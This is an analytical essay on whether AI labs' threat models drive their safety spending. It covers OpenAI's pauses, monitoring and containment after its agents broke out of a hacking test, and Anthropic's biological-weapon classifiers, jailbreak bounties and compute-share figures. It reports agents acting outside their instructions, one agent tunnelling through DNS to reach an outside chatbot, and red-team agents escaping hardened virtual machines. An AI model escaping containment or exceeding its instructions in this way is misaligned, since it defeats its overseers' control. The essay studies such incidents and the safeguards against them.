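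The agents in this incident were far less capable than the superintelligence in the 2023 scenario, and OpenAI stopped them. But they acted outside their instructions for weeks while the people supervising them missed or misread the signs. OpenAI had funded the test of hacking ability but not enough containment to run it safely.

### What the pauses and new safeguards cost

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI announced these measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the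 company had never before paused development for safety reasons.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in a training environment had exploited a gap in the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent kept running for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

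A pause is a form of spending because idle chips still cost money. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $100 million over two weeks. OpenAI's August statement does not give the number of chips affected, so we can't estimate the real cost from it. Many of those chips could have done other work, such as smaller training runs or serving customers. Customers wanted more compute, and in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

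If OpenAI redirected most of the chips, the main drawback was delay. How much the delay matters depends on what competitors do in the meantime, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

Experts told *Fortune* that the investigation into the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, Forlini reported. The midpoint of that range is more than the $7.5 million grant for outside alignment research.

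Monitoring uses compute continuously. OpenAI now uses automated systems to examine its models' internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. That 20% is a share of the monitored models' compute, so it isn't directly comparable to the fifth promised in 2023. In the fourth year of the example above, the company has 800,000 chips. If a quarter of them ran monitored models, monitoring would need another 40,000 chips, twice as many as the most generous version of the 2023 promise. That compute would help OpenAI catch misbehaviour in its current models, whereas Superalignment was supposed to find ways of controlling much more powerful ones.

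OpenAI also rebuilt its training environments. Models now train without a live internet connection, behind several separate barriers, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. This kind of red-teaming uses a lot of compute, but it found weaknesses that OpenAI could repair before training resumed.

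OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, not counting the time staff take to decide to intervene. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues for written safety documentation before any major training run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI called that standard an aspiration. Safety cases take staff time, and the largest cost may come when the evidence is too weak for training to proceed.

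### Did the threat model or the incidents drive the spending?

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". There is some support for this claim. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk. Before the break-in, OpenAI was also monitoring its products for malicious cyber activity and working with outside red teams.

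The best evidence of the threat model's influence is OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model that it had not yet released and that played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attack. It therefore required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, a stricter rule than it applied to its other models, and this monitoring used more compute.

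Even so, OpenAI reached that conclusion less than three weeks after discovering the break-in, when it had good reason to be cautious. Experts suggested that the models behind the attack might already have crossed a threshold that required a halt, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. If they were right, the framework should have stopped work earlier, and the pressure to stop came from the incident instead of the threshold.

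The gaps in OpenAI's earlier safeguards also suggest that the incidents are the explanation. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its best models and its largest training runs, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. If it had budgeted for the 2023 scenario, it would have had reason to watch powerful models most closely when testing them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access before adding new tests and monitoring.

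Legal duties might have produced some of the same spending. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments on safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. OpenAI also has a governance framework for complying with Californian and European law, but the framework mostly covers publicly released models. The model that led the break-in was for internal use only, so those laws are a weaker explanation for the new containment measures.

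The incidents therefore explain the timing and probably most of the size of the 2026 spending, while the threat model helped determine its form. This roughly fits OpenAI's approach since 2024, because a company that learns mainly by testing real models will often spend after something goes wrong. Besides working to prevent a repeat of the July attack, OpenAI searched for new escape routes and increased its monitoring of models that staff use daily, which suggests it was responding to what it had learned as well as to bad publicity. In November it was still adding to this work and preparing another round of security tests with an outside firm, Cathedral.

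## Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic paid for its main safeguards against biological weapons without waiting for an attack, whereas OpenAI spent most heavily on containment after its agents had broken out of a test. Anthropic's biological weapons threat model is also the easiest of the labs' threat models to follow because the company has published material on most of the steps from scenario to safeguard, although the main omission is how much the safeguards cost.

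Anthropic's rules for these safeguards are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for models already on sale, and ASL-3 was a stricter standard for models that crossed certain capability thresholds.

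### The scenario and the threshold

In the scenario, a person or small group with an ordinary science education wants to kill many people and uses an AI model as a tutor. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reasoned that making a biological weapon takes months and often goes wrong, so a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. Anthropic keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers. It prioritizes biological agents that could start a pandemic, because killing as many people with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, some of which the authorities could detect.

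Anthropic has not published a probability for this scenario. It wrote that AI could materially raise the likelihood of such attacks, that the methods for assessing this were very uncertain, and that even a modest increase deserved high priority because the damage could be so large. When it chooses which threats to work on, it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. The risk estimate, the second step of the chain, is therefore little more than a judgment that the worst case is bad enough to deserve priority.

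The capability threshold is more definite. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Significantly" is still vague, but Anthropic quantified it for one of its tests.

### The uplift trials

In the test, participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8–10 people, whom Anthropic hired through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The institute listed no comparable trial at any of the six other labs it examined.

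The group with only the internet scored 25% on average. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points), and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points). Anthropic reported these results as uplift of 2.53 and 1.70 times. It had set the ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of about 70%.

Opus 4 therefore scored below the threshold, but the upper end of its margin of error was 76%, compared with 53% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic could therefore say with some confidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but not that Opus 4 was. Every participant's plan in the Opus 4 trial also contained at least one critical failure, so a high score did not mean the plan would have worked.

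With so few people in each group, one unusually able participant could noticeably change the result. If one person in a group of ten scored 40 points higher, the group's average would rise by four points.

Other tests had similar results. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. They judged Sonnet 4 clearly weaker.

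### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but applied it because it could not rule this out. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

Anthropic had begun preparing earlier, when its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below the threshold but had improved on some of the relevant tasks. It decided then to build the stronger protections for its next leading model, whether or not that model needed them, so that it could practise using them. Anthropic thus had its threat model and threshold in place before it spent money on the protections.

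Under a "cannot rule it out" rule, an imprecise test leads to more spending on safeguards. If Anthropic had recruited ten times as many participants and obtained the same averages, the margin on Opus 4's score would have shrunk from 13 points to about 4, giving a range of 59–67%, below the 70% mark. The trial alone might then have cleared the model, although the Deloitte team's findings would have remained. A larger trial could also have produced a higher average.

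Anthropic has since stopped running these trials on its most capable models. It now gives ASL-3 protection to any model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. A trial on a leading model would no longer change what Anthropic does about this threat, but a trial on a weaker model could save it the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards. The drawback is that the Opus 4 trial results become less informative about the risk from each new generation of models.

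### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Critics of biological testing argue that being able to answer questions is far from being able to make a weapon. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models now score close to the maximum on most published multiple-choice tests, so these tests are no longer useful for measuring progress. On a harder test of practical virology with images, experts scored 22% and Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 48%. If such scores directly measured danger, a model would already be more useful than an expert virologist to someone working in a laboratory.

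Anthropic accepts that quizzes are not enough. Its red team argues for tests that involve real people, resemble the threat scenario and compare AI with the easiest alternative, the internet. Anthropic attempted this in its planning trials. The trials improve on quizzes, but participants only wrote plans and did not have to keep cells alive or notice a contaminated sample.

Trials in real laboratories test those skills. The 2025 trial described in the first section supports the critics, though less strongly now that models give more accurate advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another design, a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory work. They had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a small protein and confirm the result with a mass spectrometer. One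 group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. Planning and running such a study can take months, and an AI lab may release another model in that time.

The strongest evidence of uplift still comes from written tests. Novices using models from 2025, including Opus 4, did about four times as well as a comparison group on one test about human pathogens, and they beat experts on several others. Whether this carries over to laboratory work depends on how much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about that. Anthropic also doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be.

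Anthropic's case for acting rests on a reasonable chance that uplift is real, a very large potential harm, and safeguards that cost little by comparison, so it can hold even if the tests are inaccurate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attempted misuse is weak evidence of uplift, though, because an attacker who uses a model may be no more likely to succeed than one who doesn't.

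### What ASL-3 required

In Anthropic's threat model, a novice would need help for weeks, so the company concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks rather than hiding every dangerous fact. Universal jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a subject, so an attacker with one could keep asking questions for months.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users write and what Claude writes back, and block the exchange if it contains prohibited content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic added slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, a bounty for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and contractors who search online forums and black markets for jailbreaks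 for sale. Vetted customers with a legitimate need, such as life science companies, can get exemptions.

The other half of the standard protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run Claude without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, copying them would take 100 days.

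ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Opus 4 and had to meet it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier and presumably cheaper to meet.

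In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. The third level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth to withstand most operations by the leading cyber powers, and the fifth to withstand those powers' highest-priority operations. ASL-3 is meant to protect against much the same outside attackers as RAND's third level, but it is weaker against insiders. RAND's levels describe which attackers a lab can keep out, so a lab cannot work out a budget from them.

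### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers use compute every time someone uses a protected model. Sharma and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. For the version that guarded Opus 4, Anthropic promised only "moderate compute overhead". In January 2026 its researchers described a redesigned system, Constitutional Classifiers++, that added about 1%. It screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

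For a lab that spends $2 billion a year on inference (running its models for users), putting classifiers on every model would cost $474 million a year with the original method and about $20 million with the redesigned one. Actual costs would be lower because smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, remained under ASL-2 and did not need the classifiers. If protected models accounted for 60% of inference spending, the costs would be about $284 million and $12 million.

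The cheaper system is easy to justify by the methods described earlier. Covid-19 cost an estimated $16 trillion, so spending $20 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of a pandemic that bad by at least 1 in 800,000. At $474 million a year, the reduction would have to be at least about 1 in 34,000. People outside Anthropic would bear nearly all the cost of such a pandemic, so the classifiers are better evidence that a threat model influenced the company's spending than the security controls, which Anthropic would want anyway.

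A fall in spending on classifiers is weak evidence that Anthropic takes the threat less seriously, because the company has repeatedly changed them to make them stronger and cheaper. It usually runs a new bounty before a major change. It has also put less emphasis on monitoring after the fact, which it had not found useful enough to prioritise.

The bounty itself costs little. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people have taken part each month. Twenty full awards a year would come to $900,000. That cost may fall as Anthropic replaces people with compute. By October 2026 it had built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company judged the system at least as good as all the bounty participants combined, almost three months ahead of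 schedule.

Staff are the other large expense. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 to require 5–10% of employees to work on security. In May 2025 it reported that 5.2% did, counting "security-adjacent" roles. If a lab had 2,000 employees and each security worker cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, a 5.2% share (104 people) would cost $52 million a year, and a 10% share would cost $100 million.

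The percentage of staff for security work is the closest Anthropic came to writing a budget into its policy. But those employees also protect customer data and trade secrets, so only part of their cost can be attributed to the biological threat. A fixed percentage also means more security staff as the company grows, even if the threat stays the same.

Classifiers also burden users when they block harmless work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its leading public model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the earlier setting kept a biologist from getting an answer, that loss would never appear in Anthropic's accounts as safety spending.

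### Eleven months without filters

A lab can pay for a safeguard and still fail to keep it running. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), an account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the biological classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, in many cases too loosely to stop even an unsophisticated attacker.

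Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. This is some reassurance that no one exploited the gap, although the search depended on the model detecting harmful requests.

Anthropic probably didn't leave the classifiers off for contractors to save money. If each exchange cost two cents to run, all 133 million would have cost $2.7 million, and even the original classifiers would have added only about $630,000. Anthropic failed to check properly where the classifiers applied, and this also affected its estimate of risk. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic rated the biological risk from its models "very low but not negligible". Its published list of people with unfiltered access included a life science company with up to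 10,000 exemptions, cleared government users and a few hundred others, but not the 50,000 contractors.

### How the policy changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 after concluding that a lab that paused alone could leave the field to competitors with weaker safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to promote the recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other labs do not.

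For the novice with a basic science education, the safeguards are still tied fairly closely to the threshold. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. Because this commitment sets a minimum for performance, Anthropic can meet it with a cheaper system. In its plan for this threat, Anthropic also mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls", but it no longer estimates how many staff they would require.

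The link between threat model and spending is looser for the next threat, a well-funded team designing a new kind of weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models with this ability at roughly RAND's fourth security level. Its own plan is to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such work. The February threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" such a team. In May, Anthropic changed it to require a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the threat better. The new threshold also appears harder to reach, which would delay the spending that follows.

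In February Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to new kinds of weapons, partly because broader blocking could slow useful medical and biological research. It doubted that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society. Labs rarely weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks in public, as Anthropic did here, although it gave no figures for either.

Anthropic now relies more on a published list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The goals are supposed to help safety work compete for people and money inside the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who developed the original idea with METR, describes a similar purpose for the first policies, which was that staff would have to hurry to build certain protections if their company had declared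 a model unsafe without them. A goal that the company can revise puts less pressure on a budget than a rule that stops a product launch, but Anthropic completed its red-teaming goal early, which suggests that such goals put some pressure on budgets.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the rewrite's greater openness and preferred honest limits to promises that a company would not keep. It also warned that the new documents still depended mostly on Anthropic's own reporting, and that other labs might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

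Anthropic can still pause releases when no rule requires it to. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A lab can easily lose more in sales by delaying a leading model than it spends on classifiers in a year. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required such a delay if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the current policy, the decision depends much more on how much Anthropic's leaders think avoiding the risk is worth.

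## How much of the labs' work goes to safety

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are only one part of its safety work. If a lab's threat models shaped its budget, safety work of all kinds should make up a substantial share of its total work, and that share should probably grow as its AI models become more dangerous. Few labs publish this share, and the available figures measure different things.

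### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work had used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July.

Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate because it defined safety narrowly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, the company excluded any work that improved both safety and capability. It also excluded the compute that runs safety classifiers, such as those that guard against biological weapons.

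One week is a short sample, because the share of research chips used for safety can change even when the safety work doesn't. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a lab's 100 research chips. If the lab then moves 50 chips from serving customers to a new training run, it has 150 research chips, and the safety share falls from 6% to 4%.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's usual share. The second reading would be better news for safety, but the first fits better with the policies that Anthropic discussed, which included a limit on the compute available to AI research agents.

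Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so safety's share of compute can understate the effort. If a lab has 200 safety researchers and 800 others, and each of the others uses four times as much compute as a safety researcher, safety has 20% of the researchers but only 5.9% of the research compute. A 6% share of compute could therefore reflect a large safety staff or a small one whose experiments use a lot of compute.

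Anthropic could also measure the share of its research tasks devoted to safety, using data it already has. To estimate how much of its research AI performs, it collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Counting the safety tasks wouldn't give more weight to work that uses more chips, but an hour-long task would count as much as a month-long one.

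Anthropic calls these measurements prototypes, and comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. The 6% figure is self-reported for now, but it is more informative than a promise because it describes compute the company had already used.

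### One lab, three safety shares

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that labs publish reports on their compute use and gives an example for a hypothetical lab. The lab uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities, 4% for other research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while 7% sits idle. (The rounded figures add up to 98%.) If all the other research is safety research, the lab's safety share can be calculated in at least three ways: about 6% of research compute, 4% of all compute, or 8% of all compute with the classifiers included.

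| Definition of the safety share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 4 ÷ (64 + 4) | 6% |
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | (4 + 4) ÷ 100 | 8% |

All three results are correct. A lab that wanted to look good could publish the 8%, and a critic could answer with the 4%.

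Safety's share can also rise sharply when a lab cuts other research. Larsen and Dean propose slowing AI development by moving compute away from capabilities. In their second example, capabilities research falls to 19% of compute, while safety research and classifiers each rise to 11%. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, though safety research gets less than three times as much compute as before. The cut to capabilities research alone would have raised the share to 17%.

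Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The 37% would exceed that target. Anthropic's 6% is far below it, but the comparison isn't direct, because the target is a share of money and covers a wider range of work.

Around 4% of Anthropic's total compute probably goes to safety. Gan infers from the company's accounts that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If the remaining 62–73% all went to research and development, safety's 6% share of that would be 3.7–4.4% of the total. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Four percent of that would be about $400 million.

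This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter and counts Anthropic's other internal uses of compute as research. It also leaves out salaries and classifiers. But it suggests that a small percentage can be a large sum. Compute spending is growing fourfold each year, so safety research's share could halve in a year and its compute budget would still double.

### What Anthropic told investors

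Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post.

The prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors can therefore legally spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but the stated purpose doesn't specify an amount.

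Ordinary shareholders will have little power to make Anthropic spend more or less on safety. A company that the founders control will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to the prospectus figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The amended filing also listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy compute in the future (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on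 $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). At the third quarter's rate of compute spending, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to use that much compute.

None of these totals separates safety research from capabilities research or serving customers, or shows the cost of classifiers, red teams or security staff. One reason is that, as Gan reports from the prospectus, Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and moves chips between customers, internal work and the development of new models. A contract for a new data centre therefore doesn't show how much safety research will happen there.

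Because safety research shares a pool of compute with other work, long contracts don't fix its share either. Anthropic could double its safety research compute without buying any chips by moving another 6% of its research compute to safety. It would have to give up whatever those chips were doing before, and the company says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply. Cash is less of a constraint. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

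Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. It will admit outside evaluators regardless of what other labs do, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Its business plan depends on AI that speeds up AI research, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic paused new releases a month later, which is consistent with this conclusion because a lab can hold back a finished model while developing the next one.

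Taking compute from capabilities research may be the way to expand safety work that hurts customers least. In Gan's model, a lab can take compute for safety from its customers or from capabilities research, and the loss is measured in service to customers, including delays to better models. Once capabilities research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute, taking compute from it achieves a given reduction in risk with less loss to customers. If all the compute that doesn't go to customers goes to capabilities research, Anthropic is above that threshold when customers get 27% of its compute and just below it when they get 38%. Taking much compute from capabilities research would slow Anthropic down, which it is unwilling to do alone.

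### Counting papers

Outsiders can count publications more easily than chips, and anyone can repeat the count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted the research that three labs had listed on their websites up to the end of 2025: 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose list begins only in 2023.

Finke gave a Gemini model only the title of each work, and the model estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Any work with a safety probability above 50% counted as safety, so one at 51% counted as much as one at 99%. Finke then fitted a curve for each lab to show how the safety share had changed over time.

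The results did not match the labs' reputations. Anthropic's share had fallen steadily and OpenAI's had risen, and Finke thought someone judging only by recent output might rank the two equally. Google DeepMind's share was lower and had risen slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to lead, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind level behind it.

Finke warned against reading much into the differences. The three labs' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, even though Finke used a fairly lenient 90% standard. A paper in Google DeepMind's index also isn't equivalent to a post on OpenAI's website, since OpenAI seems to publish posts only for more substantial work. Anthropic's decline might mean only that its product teams had started to write more.

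The counts are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so moving one post from "capabilities" to "safety" would raise OpenAI's safety share in an average year by 17 percentage points.

Readers who commented on a forum version of Finke's count pointed out that it missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. If, for example, 40 of the 86 posts were about safety and the alignment blog had 30 more, Anthropic's share would be 60% instead of 47%. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

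Another commenter doubted that counting publications could show how much of the labs' work goes to safety. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. More importantly, labs publish much of their safety research but keep secret most of their research on making language models more capable, so a lab could put 95% of its effort into capabilities and still publish mostly safety papers.

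I find this objection hard to answer with public data.

Finke suggested that labs would publish successful capabilities research after a delay of about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely share it. The count is therefore better evidence of what labs choose to publish than of how they divide their effort. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind also told Finke that they had more trouble getting resources or permission to publish, and the count would miss any safety papers that never got permission.

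Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise. Its graders can judge the quality of safety work and consider conduct that never leads to a paper. But a grade can't be converted into a share of compute or staff, since a small, excellent team might earn a better grade than a large, mediocre one. The index also found that stated commitments at three labs didn't reliably reflect what the labs did, which is a reason to check whatever labs report about their own resources.

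### Can anyone separate safety from product work?

A common argument against publishing the share of a lab's work that goes to safety is that safety and product work overlap too much to separate. For example, a method for finding out why a model gave a wrong answer can help researchers both detect deception and build a better model.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that a rule for classifying work as capabilities can be useful even though the boundary is fuzzy. They want a definition that experts would apply roughly the same way and that labs couldn't escape by relabelling their work. Their rule counts unclear cases as capabilities. They would also spend little effort classifying activities that use hardly any compute, since these barely affect the total.

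Anthropic also left out work with both purposes when it arrived at its 6% figure, so a lab can make an estimate on similar terms. A lab could go further and publish a low figure that excludes the mixed work and a high figure that includes it. If the figures were 6% and 25%, readers would at least know how much depended on the definition of safety work.

Under the strict rule, a lab that had to meet a minimum safety share would get no credit for safety methods that also improved its products, even though those are the methods it is most likely to keep using. Westover and Sheffield have in mind a limit on capabilities research, and for that purpose this drawback matters less than stopping labs from disguising capabilities research as safety.

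Outside auditors could check the classification. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that third parties verify the reports. In the full version of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each lab would log every job's type, user, chips, model and data, and the public report would add up the hours.

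Dean and Larsen acknowledge that labs could cheat the basic version of this system. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to confirm that a lab has cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. But if the error is in percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that the lab in their first example uses for safety research. These audits would be much better at verifying a slowdown than a small safety budget.

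### No division by threat

None of these measures divides safety work by threat. Anthropic's 6% is a single figure for all safety research, and Finke's categories were safety, capabilities and other. Larsen and Dean's example comes closest because it lists classifiers separately. Classifiers mostly guard against misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, while much safety research is about keeping models under their developers' control. But the example doesn't separate biological from cyber misuse, and it has no category for concentration of power.

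Two labs could each report that 6% of their work goes to safety, even if one devoted almost all of that work to loss of control and the other to biological weapons. An outsider who had read both labs' threat models couldn't tell from these figures whether either lab had followed its own.

Labs could partly show how they divide safety compute among threats by recording the relevant threat in each entry of their compute logs. Work on a biological classifier would be easy to label. Research on how models work internally would be harder to label because it could help with several threats at once, so labs would need a category for shared work. Even an incomplete breakdown would let readers compare a lab's stated priorities with its use of compute, which they can't do with only a total for safety's share.

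## AI hacking and the money for cyber defence in 2026

Spending on cyber defence is easier to track than a lab's other safety spending. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced cyber defence programmes in 2026 and published dollar amounts for them. The US Congress publicly debates the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services.

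The threat also became much more concrete during the year. OpenAI had included cyber attacks in its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). A letter from Rep. Latta's office on flaws discovered by AI cites Reuters reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs about Anthropic's models by 10 April, and that Japan launched a financial task force two weeks later.

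### Credits and cash from the labs

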